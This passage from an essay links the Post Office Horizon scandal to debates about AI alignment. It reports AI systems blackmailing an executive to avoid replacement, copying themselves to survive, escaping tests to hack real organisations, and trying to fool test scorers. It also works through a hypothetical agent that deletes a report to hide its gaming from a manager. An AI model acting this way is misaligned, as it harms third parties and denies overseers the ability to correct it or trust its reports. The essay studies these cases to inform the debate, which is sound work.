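The Law Commission's reasoning resembled the view that *Creative Computing* had taught its readers in the 1970s. Its 1997 report quoted the legal scholar Colin Tapper, who thought most computer errors were either immediately detectable or caused by people entering wrong data. Horizon's errors were often neither, but the Post Office then told subpostmasters that the fault must be theirs, as HAL told the crew. Nothing on record suggests that either body got the idea from a film, and both had more ordinary reasons for holding it. The commission wanted trials to run smoothly, and the Post Office wanted to recover money and protect the reputation of an expensive system.

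Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters either. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a store detective without technical expertise could vouch for a shop's computerised tills. A Post Office manager might have met the same test for Horizon. Many subpostmasters also pleaded guilty before any court examined the evidence. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it found that the Post Office had known of serious reliability problems in Horizon and had failed to disclose them. If it had disclosed them, defendants could have rebutted the presumption.

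### What the drama set off

ITV broadcast *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* over four nights from 1 January 2024. It follows Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster who organised others to sue the Post Office. By then, reporters had been writing about Horizon for almost fifteen years. A High Court judge had found in December 2019 that bugs in the system could cause false shortfalls, and a public inquiry was under way.

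Still, courts had quashed only about 93 of the 900 or so convictions. On 10 January 2024, less than a week after the last episode, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a law to clear the remaining victims. Parliament passed it that May, overturning hundreds of convictions without requiring each person to appeal. A petition to strip Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, of an honour passed a million signatures, and she gave the honour back.

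Without the broadcast, many victims would probably still have cleared their names eventually through the courts, and the inquiry would have continued. It is much less certain that Parliament would have taken the unusual step of quashing convictions itself, or done so that year. The government acted within days of the broadcast, although the facts had been public since 2019. This is stronger evidence of influence than a president's recollection of a film.

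The drama had much less effect on the rule of evidence. Campaigners had raised the problem long before the broadcast. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, set out reforms that the Ministry of Justice had asked for, and traced the warning back to a submission to MPs in January 2011. In April 2024, three months after the drama, the government told the House of Lords that almost all criminal cases relied on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. Baroness Kidron, who has campaigned for reform, later quoted this reply in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, and asked how computers could be allowed to remain above the law if they were so pervasive.

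A new government opened a call for evidence on 21 January 2025. Its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, said that the Horizon scandal had proved the presumption flawed. The call closed on 15 April, and peers were still asking for the outcome eleven months later.

### Where reform stands

In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption could create "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But she said that computer evidence now included text messages, emails, medical records and vehicle licensing printouts, and that requiring proof for all of it could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. Levitt saw a better case for a rule limited to convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence, according to the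 transcript on Parallel Parliament.

In March, Chakrabarti proposed a new version designed to meet this objection, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, so an undisputed text message would have caused no delay. A court would have had to satisfy itself that any other computer evidence, such as a disputed Horizon balance, was reliable.

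Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters since his time as an MP, cited a letter in which the minister herself described stricter rules abroad. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. German systems must meet formal test protocols, and India requires evidence to be authenticated through a statutory procedure. Arbuthnot observed that the criminal courts in these countries were still functioning.

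The government preferred to change the rules of court, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on the understanding that this work would continue. Arbuthnot was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, but said this approach left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable" (Parallel Parliament). The bill became law that spring.

On 1 May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, a group of judges and lawyers that writes the rules for criminal courts, considered draft rules. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. They approved the draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* describes the proposed rules as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence,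 so they would tighten practice without abolishing the presumption.

The next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which came into force on 5 October, did not include the draft or amend the part of the rules where the committee had planned to put it. An English court could therefore still presume in October 2026, almost three years after the broadcast, that a computer had been working properly.

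Meanwhile, the Post Office was also defending Capture, a faulty accounting program that some branches had used before Horizon. In the March debate, Lord Beamish described the first appeal over Capture. The convicted subpostmaster had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result. The government had agreed to compensate Capture's victims, but the Post Office opposed the appeal. Beamish said the Post Office seemed to be "carrying on the argument that the computer cannot be wrong".

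## How stories of treacherous computers frame the debate about AI alignment

The debate about AI alignment focuses mostly on treacherous computers, rather than on computers that people treat as infallible, as the Post Office did with its own. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Both sides cite films. Critics say that the fear of rogue AI comes from *The Terminator* and has little to do with real machines, while people who take the danger seriously often use HAL to explain what they mean.

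### The Terminator objection

The best-known statement of the objection is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 *Scientific American* article by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people want to dominate others because evolution gave them a survival instinct, and that AI never had to evolve. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a record of the online argument that followed, opens with LeCun's summary that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do".

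LeCun later blamed films more directly. According to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023), he said that *The Terminator* and similar films had conditioned people to see superintelligent AI as a threat, and called the fear of extinction "preposterous". The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

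The claim about films is the weaker part of the objection, because the surveys provide little evidence that films frightened the public, and an idea that comes from a film can still be true. The claim about drives is more serious because, if correct, it would be evidence against the danger regardless of what films have shown.

Scientists worried about controlling machines long before *The Terminator*. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people had "better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. I. J. Good, who later advised Kubrick on *2001*, discussed in 1965 whether people could control a machine much cleverer than themselves, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

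Wiener used fiction too, but he chose "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw". In both stories, magic does what somebody asked for and the result is a disaster. The modern argument about alignment has much more in common with these stories than with *The Terminator*.

### An argument that needs no malice

Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a system that can carry out a task by itself, to get the number of unresolved customer complaints down to zero by Friday. The argument then goes as follows:

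1. The company wants satisfied customers, but it has given the agent a number to reduce. Usually, though not always, reducing the number also satisfies the customers.
2. A capable agent can find ways to reduce the number that the company didn't think of, such as marking complaints as resolved without reading them.
3. A manager who noticed this would reopen the complaints and stop the agent. The agent is therefore more likely to reach zero if she doesn't notice.
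4. Something similar is true of almost any goal. An agent is more likely to achieve it if the agent keeps running, keeps its access to other systems and keeps the same instructions. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps.
5. More capable agents have more ways of avoiding correction, and people find it harder to catch them.

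Suppose that answering the complaints properly gives the agent a 60% chance of reaching zero by Friday. Marking them all as resolved has a 50% chance, because it fails if the manager reads her weekly report, which she does half the time. Marking them as resolved and deleting the report has a 90% chance. An agent that picks the plan most likely to succeed will delete the report, whether or not it hates the manager, wants power or is conscious.

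A less capable agent that couldn't delete the report would have answered the complaints properly, since 60% is better than 50%. Like HAL's, its good record would have been misleading. The company might have concluded that the agent shared its aims, and been surprised when a more capable version did not.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a simpler example in the 2019 debate. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun replied that engineers would have to be very foolish to build a powerful machine with such an objective and no safeguards. So they agreed that a badly designed machine could be dangerous, but disagreed about how hard it is to design a good one. In the complaints example, the company could forbid the agent to delete reports, but it would also have to think of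 every other way the agent could keep the manager from finding out.

In Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says that the argument rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works. A person you ask for a cup of coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources.

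That is true of people, but a person fetching coffee also wants to keep her friends, stay out of prison and get home for dinner, so most extreme plans would sacrifice something she values. An AI system needs to get such restraint from its training. Today's language models have learned much of it, so they are less like Russell's coffee robot than the older arguments implied. Researchers can observe whether that restraint holds when a model is working hard on a narrow task.

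### HAL's conflicting instructions

*2001* hardly explains HAL's behaviour, but Clarke explained it in his novel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), which Peter Hyams filmed two years later. HAL's designers had built it to process information accurately and hide nothing. Officials then ordered it to hide from Bowman and Poole that the real purpose of the mission was to investigate a signal from an alien monolith. In the film, HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, complains that HAL was told to lie "by people who find it easy to lie".

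LIMSWiki's *HAL (robot)* explains that killing the crew let HAL follow both instructions, because no one would be left to keep the secret from. The table compares this with HAL's other options.

| HAL's options | Reports fully and accurately | Keeps the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Bowman and Poole the purpose | Yes | No |
| Lie to them about it | No | Yes |
| Say that it may not discuss the purpose | Only in part | Yes, though they learn that there is one |
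| Kill them | Yes, since nobody is left to mislead | Yes |

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, killing the crew ranks as HAL's best option only because keeping them alive isn't one of the goals used to compare its options. The officials should have told HAL which of its two instructions took priority and what it must never do to carry out either one.

Writers on AI use HAL to illustrate several faults. Chandra says that HAL became paranoid, which describes a breakdown more than a deduction. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) uses HAL to represent the danger of obedience and Skynet to represent the danger of rebellion. In *AI systems can easily lie and deceive us*, Alimardani describes a HAL that defies its orders because being shut down would jeopardise the mission, much like Russell's coffee robot. HAL is useful for explaining breakdown, excessive obedience and disobedience, but the character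 isn't evidence of which fault a real system is likely to have.

HAL's conflict between honesty and secrecy is realistic. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to be honest, and a shop that uses the chatbot tells it to keep the discount rules secret. A customer then asks whether she could get a lower price. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, deals with such conflicts by ranking its own rules above a business's instructions, and a business's instructions above the user's. The chatbot can also keep the secret without lying by saying that it isn't able to discuss discounts, and HAL could have answered the crew in the same way.

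In other ways, HAL is a poor model of current AI. HAL treats its two instructions like axioms and finds the one action that satisfies both. A language model learns its behaviour from examples and follows instructions imperfectly, so a conflict is more likely to make it ignore one instruction or give a muddled answer. HAL also controls much more than a shop's chatbot does, including the crew's air supply. That difference is smaller for AI agents, since companies give them passwords and let them run programs.

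Brookings gives better examples from outside fiction, such as a recommendation system that kept people watching YouTube by promoting controversy and misinformation. The system did this without malice or consciousness. But Brookings exaggerates when it writes that all current AI systems pursue the goals people give them "with relentless efficiency", since chatbots sometimes fail to follow part of a request.

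### Forecasts written as stories

Some researchers who worry about alignment also write fiction about it. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents gradually take over the work of AI research. When staff find evidence that the latest agent is misaligned, the company has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the company keeps using it, and later AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control, though only a few hold much power.

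*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published that September, is mostly argument, but its middle chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that escapes from its developer, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow this plot. They compare the problem to playing chess against a much stronger program, where a beginner can predict that the program will win without knowing what moves it will make.

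A story like this is easier to argue with than a general claim such as "advanced AI could escape human control," which leaves so much out. Its writers have to specify which computers the AI runs on, who notices that something is wrong and why nobody switches it off, so a reader can point to the step she finds implausible. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also published the forecasts behind their timeline, and critics soon found fault with the mathematics.

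Readers may mistake a vivid story for a probable one. Adding a detail to a scenario can make it feel more probable, even though the detail can't raise its probability, because it is one more thing that has to be true. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with professional forecasters at a conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though its scenario included the first group's.

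Readers who find a hole in the story of Sable can mistakenly conclude that AI is safe, when they have shown only that this story won't happen. If AI could cause a catastrophe in 30 mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1% chance, every individual story would be very unlikely, but the chance of a catastrophe would be 30%. This example doesn't help estimate the real chance, which depends on arguments and evidence outside the story.

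The title *AI 2027* caused a misunderstanding of its own. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been the single most likely year for human-level AI in their forecasts, but that their median estimates were somewhat later, so they had thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive after 2027.

Stories of takeover also depend on an extremely reliable machine. An AI that got each of 100 essential steps right 99% of the time would complete them all without a mistake only 37% of the time. A real system might be able to repair its errors, but a writer can leave out the errors, as film-makers do with gadgets that have to work for the plot to continue.

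Yudkowsky himself warned in 2007 against what he called generalising from fictional evidence, and complained about discussions of AI that start from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Writers and film-makers choose how their stories end, so the endings of these films and of the Sable story are not evidence of what would happen.

### Scary stories about real chatbots

True stories can mislead as well. Quanta Magazine's essay examines one that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television and in the *New York Times*. In Harari's version, OpenAI's model GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. It told a worker there that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle for it.

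Quanta Magazine reports that researchers had told the model to hire somebody on TaskRabbit, had given it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and nudged it when it lost track of the task. *The TaskRabbit example*, by the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, confirms that people helped the model when it got stuck on things that seemed trivial. They did this to explore what slightly better models might soon be able to do.

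Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told another of these stories to a London audience in 2025. He said that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers were going to replace it, and that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". The transcripts, from the testing organisation Apollo Research, show that the researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost". They had also given it a company email saying that its replacement would not share this goal, and explaining how it might copy itself.

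Quanta Magazine concludes that stories of treacherous computers reveal more about people than about language models. People are more afraid of a machine that wants something than of one that knows a lot, and AI companies benefit from stories that make their products seem powerful. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo adds that a machine could care about surviving only if it had something like a living body, which it had to maintain and could lose; today's models have no such body.

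An event can resemble a story about a treacherous computer without being good evidence that the machine is treacherous. An observation supports an explanation only if it is more likely when the explanation is true than when it is false. Suppose that testers tell a model to pursue its goal at all costs, and that a model with a strong tendency to preserve itself would then copy itself in 90% of tests, while a merely obedient one would do so in 60%. Seeing a model copy itself would multiply the odds that it has the tendency by only 1.5. If testers gave no such instruction, and the obedient model copied itself in only 1% of tests while the other still did so in 90%, the same observation would multiply the odds by 90.

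But Quanta Magazine's case does little to weaken the argument about alignment. Hinton told the magazine that a machine would work out that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Such a machine could protect itself even if Di Paolo is right that it wouldn't truly care, just as a chess program protects its king without caring about it. Mitchell, who thinks people overestimate what AI can do, also told the magazine that systems with access to a bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing". In the TaskRabbit test, GPT-4 came up with the lie about a vision impairment itself.

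The science writer Philip Ball makes a stronger version of the point about publicity in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. A wish for publicity might explain why a company would announce that its model tricked a TaskRabbit worker, but it explains less well why companies admitted, a few months after Quanta Magazine's essay appeared, that their models had broken into other people's computers.

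### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 it emerged that AI agents had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ajeya Cotra investigated the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In her account, which Platformer quotes, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the program that would score their test, so that they could find better ways to undermine it, and they hardly ever considered alerting a human.

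Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported its own incidents that month. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026), the company had reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left a connection open. One model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while another stopped once it concluded that its target had nothing to do with the exercise.

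Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported similar behaviour in its own tests of a Claude model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and that this affected real people and organisations. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, according to TechSpot.

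Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, while six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Neither figure is the rate at which Claude misbehaves in ordinary use, because both sets of tests asked models to hack something and ran them without the safeguards that the public versions have. The institute had also deliberately given the model internet access.

Journalists immediately noticed the resemblance to fiction. The Irish Times made the comparison in its headline, *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026), and Branch wrote in a newspaper column that the OpenAI incident "reads like a science-fiction movie". In *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) discussed killer AI in cinema on NPR. The US Senate called its hearing "Rogue AI". Painter (2026), METR's president, took a more sober approach in *Chris Painter's testimony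 to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, saying that policymakers should have factual information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems".

The observations partly support the critics. The OpenAI agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to rule anyone, so LeCun and Pinker were right that an intelligent system need not want to dominate. But the agents still attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test, and they tried to fool the scorer, which corresponds to deleting the manager's report. This behavior is very close to what the alignment argument predicts.

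The incidents are also better evidence than the stories in Quanta Magazine's essay, because the developers had not asked for what happened. A sceptic can fairly reply that people had told the models to hack and, in Anthropic's tests, had told them that the targets were simulated. According to a list by the campaigner Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this claim.

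The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why one of them carried on when it had good reason to think the system was real. TechSpot reports that Anthropic has since described two alignment problems: models explained away evidence that they were not in a simulation, and they pursued a narrow goal recklessly.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already recorded 44 incidents involving the agents of leading AI companies. Some agents did things their users had not wanted, and others escaped from tests or made up results. Faked results are a problem of reliability as well as alignment, because a user who gets a false report has been misled, whatever the reason, and would be wise to check the next one.

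The policy expert Peter Wallich told Fortune (2026) that, until recently, people had frequently dismissed misalignment "as science fiction". Some still link the alarm to films. Steven Greenhut's R Street Institute article, *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), begins with people "steeped in dystopian movies" who are tempted to build a bunker. Hiltzik, in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), is also sceptical about extinction, but he traces the current version of the fear to the incidents themselves. He thinks people should worry about the humans behind the machines.

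### Low risk, for now

A misaligned AI system might be unable to do much damage, so evidence that AI systems can be misaligned is not evidence that they are about to cause a catastrophe. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

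The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say the company removed nothing and their conclusions did not change.

In 2026, AI models may have been safe largely because their abilities were limited, rather than because they shared human aims. This protection could weaken as models became more capable. If so, people who expected the models of 2026 to wipe out humanity were afraid of the wrong machines, and people who felt safe because they trusted the models' aims were also mistaken. Films do little to prepare audiences for a machine that is misaligned but limited, because Skynet and Colossus are treacherous and extremely capable from the start.

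Those limitations are shrinking. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, had already concluded that a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without any human knowing, was plausible inside AI companies, because the agents there might be both able to start one and inclined to. In November, METR again judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

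## Do stories about AI make AI systems less reliable?

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, including plot summaries of *2001*, fan fiction about Skynet and decades of argument over whether AI will turn on people. Some researchers think this material makes real AI systems behave worse. If they are right, stories about treacherous computers affect the machines as well as the public, and an AI system might one day betray its users partly because it was trained on so much writing about AI doing so.

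### From predicting an AI to acting like one

The idea follows from how developers train chatbots. In pretraining, a model learns to predict how a text continues. If a story opens with an engineer telling a ship's computer that she will switch it off, the model will probably continue with the computer resisting, because computers in such stories usually do.

A model that has only been pretrained treats the words "You are an AI assistant" in much the same way. It continues with whatever an AI would plausibly do, based on its training text. Post-training then teaches it to be one particular assistant that is helpful and honest and doesn't threaten anybody.

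But post-training can't cover every situation. An office agent that finds an email about its own replacement may have had no post-training on anything similar, and may fall back on the general idea of an AI that it learned earlier in training. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. Nonfiction could also cause it. A research paper on how an AI might deceive its testers describes the same behaviour as a thriller does, perhaps in more usable detail.

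### Four models trained on different text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models from scratch, which let them decide exactly what text the models learned from. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), making it far smaller than commercial models. Each learned from 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then from 50 billion more of mostly higher-quality text in a second stage called midtraining.

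The researchers trained four main versions. The baseline learned from ordinary text, including text about AI. For the filtered version, the researchers removed most of the text about AI. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs misbehaved in one version's documents and behaved well in the other's.

The filter was a blocklist of 685 terms. Some, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "large language models", removed a document on their own. Others removed a document only when they appeared in pairs, such as "robot" with "kills" or "dangerous". The blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining text. Only 32 of its terms were names of fictional machines, and the words that triggered it most often were technical ones such as "neural networks". It also removed a news report about a university discussion of military ethics.

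To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions with the help of another AI model. Each question puts the model being tested in a difficult situation and offers it two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. One question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, asks the model to design its own successor. The model can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values.

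The invented documents described AIs in situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with more than 2,700 documents of each kind per question. They were written as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, to see whether any effect went beyond the situations in the documents.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns give the results after identical post-training, when the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

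| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Matching, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Before post-training, the results mostly fit the hypothesis. Removing text about AI cut misaligned choices by 14 percentage points, and adding examples of good behaviour cut them by 36. Failure to understand the questions doesn't explain the filtered model's result, because random guessing would have produced the misaligned choice half the time.

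The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them raised misaligned choices by only six points on the matching questions and made no difference on the held-out ones. The ordinary text may already have contained so much alarming material that another 1% hardly mattered.

### The model that got better

After post-training, the model with added misaligned examples chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. This is the opposite of what self-fulfilling misalignment predicts.

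The timing of the bad examples seems to matter. Tice and colleagues also trained a model with bad examples only in midtraining, and it chose the misaligned action 42% of the time after post-training. The model that scored 21% had the same midtraining documents, plus ten times as many bad examples in pretraining. The extra examples apparently halved the final rate of misaligned choices.

The researchers suggest that many early examples of bad behaviour give a model a clearer representation of it, which makes the behaviour easier to target in post-training. That might be right, but they admit they don't fully understand the pattern. They also trained each version only once because of the cost, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

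Choosing between two written options is also very different from running a company's email. These models were too small for realistic tests with tools, so the percentages measure which option a model picks when told it is an AI, and may not predict what it would do.

They also don't measure how often the model gets ordinary tasks right. On seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, arithmetic and similar skills, the post-trained baseline averaged 49%, the model with misaligned examples 46% and the one with aligned examples 45%. Both kinds of examples therefore came with a similar small loss of accuracy. If stories about treacherous computers make a model less reliable, they would mainly affect what it does when its instructions conflict with its users' interests, and have much less effect on its accuracy on tasks like arithmetic. The researchers didn't test whether stories about infallible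 computers make a model too confident in wrong answers.

### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

The public argument about fiction began with a test of much larger models. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 leading models from several companies in an invented office. In the best-known version, the model was "Alex", an email agent at a company called Summit Bridge with instructions to serve American interests. The emails it read showed that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, would replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair.

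Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Johnson in 96 of 100 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80. The researchers had repeatedly revised the scenario to make blackmail by Claude models more likely and had closed off the alternatives, so these figures don't estimate how AI agents behave in offices. For instance, Johnson's colleagues had already failed to change his mind, and the chief executive could not be reached. When there was no threat to the model and no conflict over goals, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone.

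The scenario is close to the plot of *2001*, in which HAL learns that the crew plan to disconnect it. A model that continues stories might well continue this one with a betrayal. But three of the results fit that explanation poorly.

GPT-4o blackmailed Johnson in 15 runs and Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10, far fewer than newer models from the same companies. All of these models were presumably trained on a lot of science fiction, so something else must explain the gap. Perhaps the older and smaller models were worse at spotting the opportunity, or had different post-training.

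In another scenario, the emails guaranteed that the model would stay in place, but the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. Every model still leaked secret documents to a supposed competitor in at least some runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 99 of 100. The general argument for misalignment, that a system does whatever serves the goal it has been given, seems to explain this better than stories about machines that fight to survive.

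Finally, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. In 107 of 500 runs, it said the situation was real, and it blackmailed Johnson in 59 of those (55%). In 324 runs, it said it was in a test, and it blackmailed him in 21 of those (6.5%). If the model had been playing a villain in what it thought was fiction, one might expect more blackmail when it said it was in a test. However, a model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested, and Anthropic warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its actions.

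### What Anthropic changed

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to explain the blackmail and prevent it. They considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether the behaviour had spread from training on other skills, or whether gaps in safety training had left the model to fall back on pretraining. They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of conversations, with no examples of an agent using tools such as email.

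One piece of evidence comes from a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name, though it still misbehaved often. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude, so that less of it carried over when the model played "Alex".

The researchers then tried to change the model's default idea of what an AI is like. They took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The stories weren't about blackmail. After some ordinary chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that hadn't been trained on the stories.

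A larger set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described a character's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. In experiments that added about 12,000 such stories to the other documents, misbehaviour fell to between a third and three-quarters of its level with the documents alone. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the calm characters mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

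Training on ethical advice worked even better relative to the amount of data used. In the training conversations, the assistant advised a user who faced a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, rather than facing one itself. Three million tokens of these conversations cut misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. This result can't be compared directly with the fall from 65% to 19%, which concerned blackmail alone and a different starting model.

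The improvement depended mostly on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no advice. Surprisingly, examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. It fell to 3% when the examples also explained the reasons for refusing.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, that score is weak evidence of good character because Anthropic had trained both on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. A zero also doesn't rule out other kinds of misalignment,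 as the break-ins Anthropic reported two months later showed.

### Whether science fiction was to blame

Anthropic gave the public a simpler explanation in a statement on X, saying that the original source of Claude's blackmail behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives*). Reporters turned this into a story about novels and films, as in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

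The technical post makes the more modest claim that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, and it describes no experiment that separates the effect of fiction from that of other text. The internet text mentioned in the company's statement would also include news reports, forum arguments and the writings of safety researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic.

Stories about well-behaved AIs may improve a model whatever made it misbehave, just as a driving course may reduce accidents among people who have never seen a car chase in a film. The success of these stories therefore doesn't show that science fiction caused the misbehavior. By the same reasoning, the success of ethical advice, which contained no stories about AI, doesn't rule out science fiction as a cause.

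Fiction and gaps in training could both be causes. Pretraining on seventy years of science fiction may give a model the idea that a cornered AI resorts to blackmail, and a gap in safety training may leave the model free to act on it. Anthropic could change only its training, and did so, but a headline that mentions only the fiction leaves that cause out.

This resembles Kitzinger's "sci-fi alibi", in which people promoting a technology blame fiction for the public's worries. Here fiction would be blamed for the technology's own faults. IFLScience pointed out that Anthropic had agreed the year before to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said AI developers had used their books without permission. But the alibi came mostly from the headlines, because Anthropic's researchers had put the main responsibility on their own safety training.

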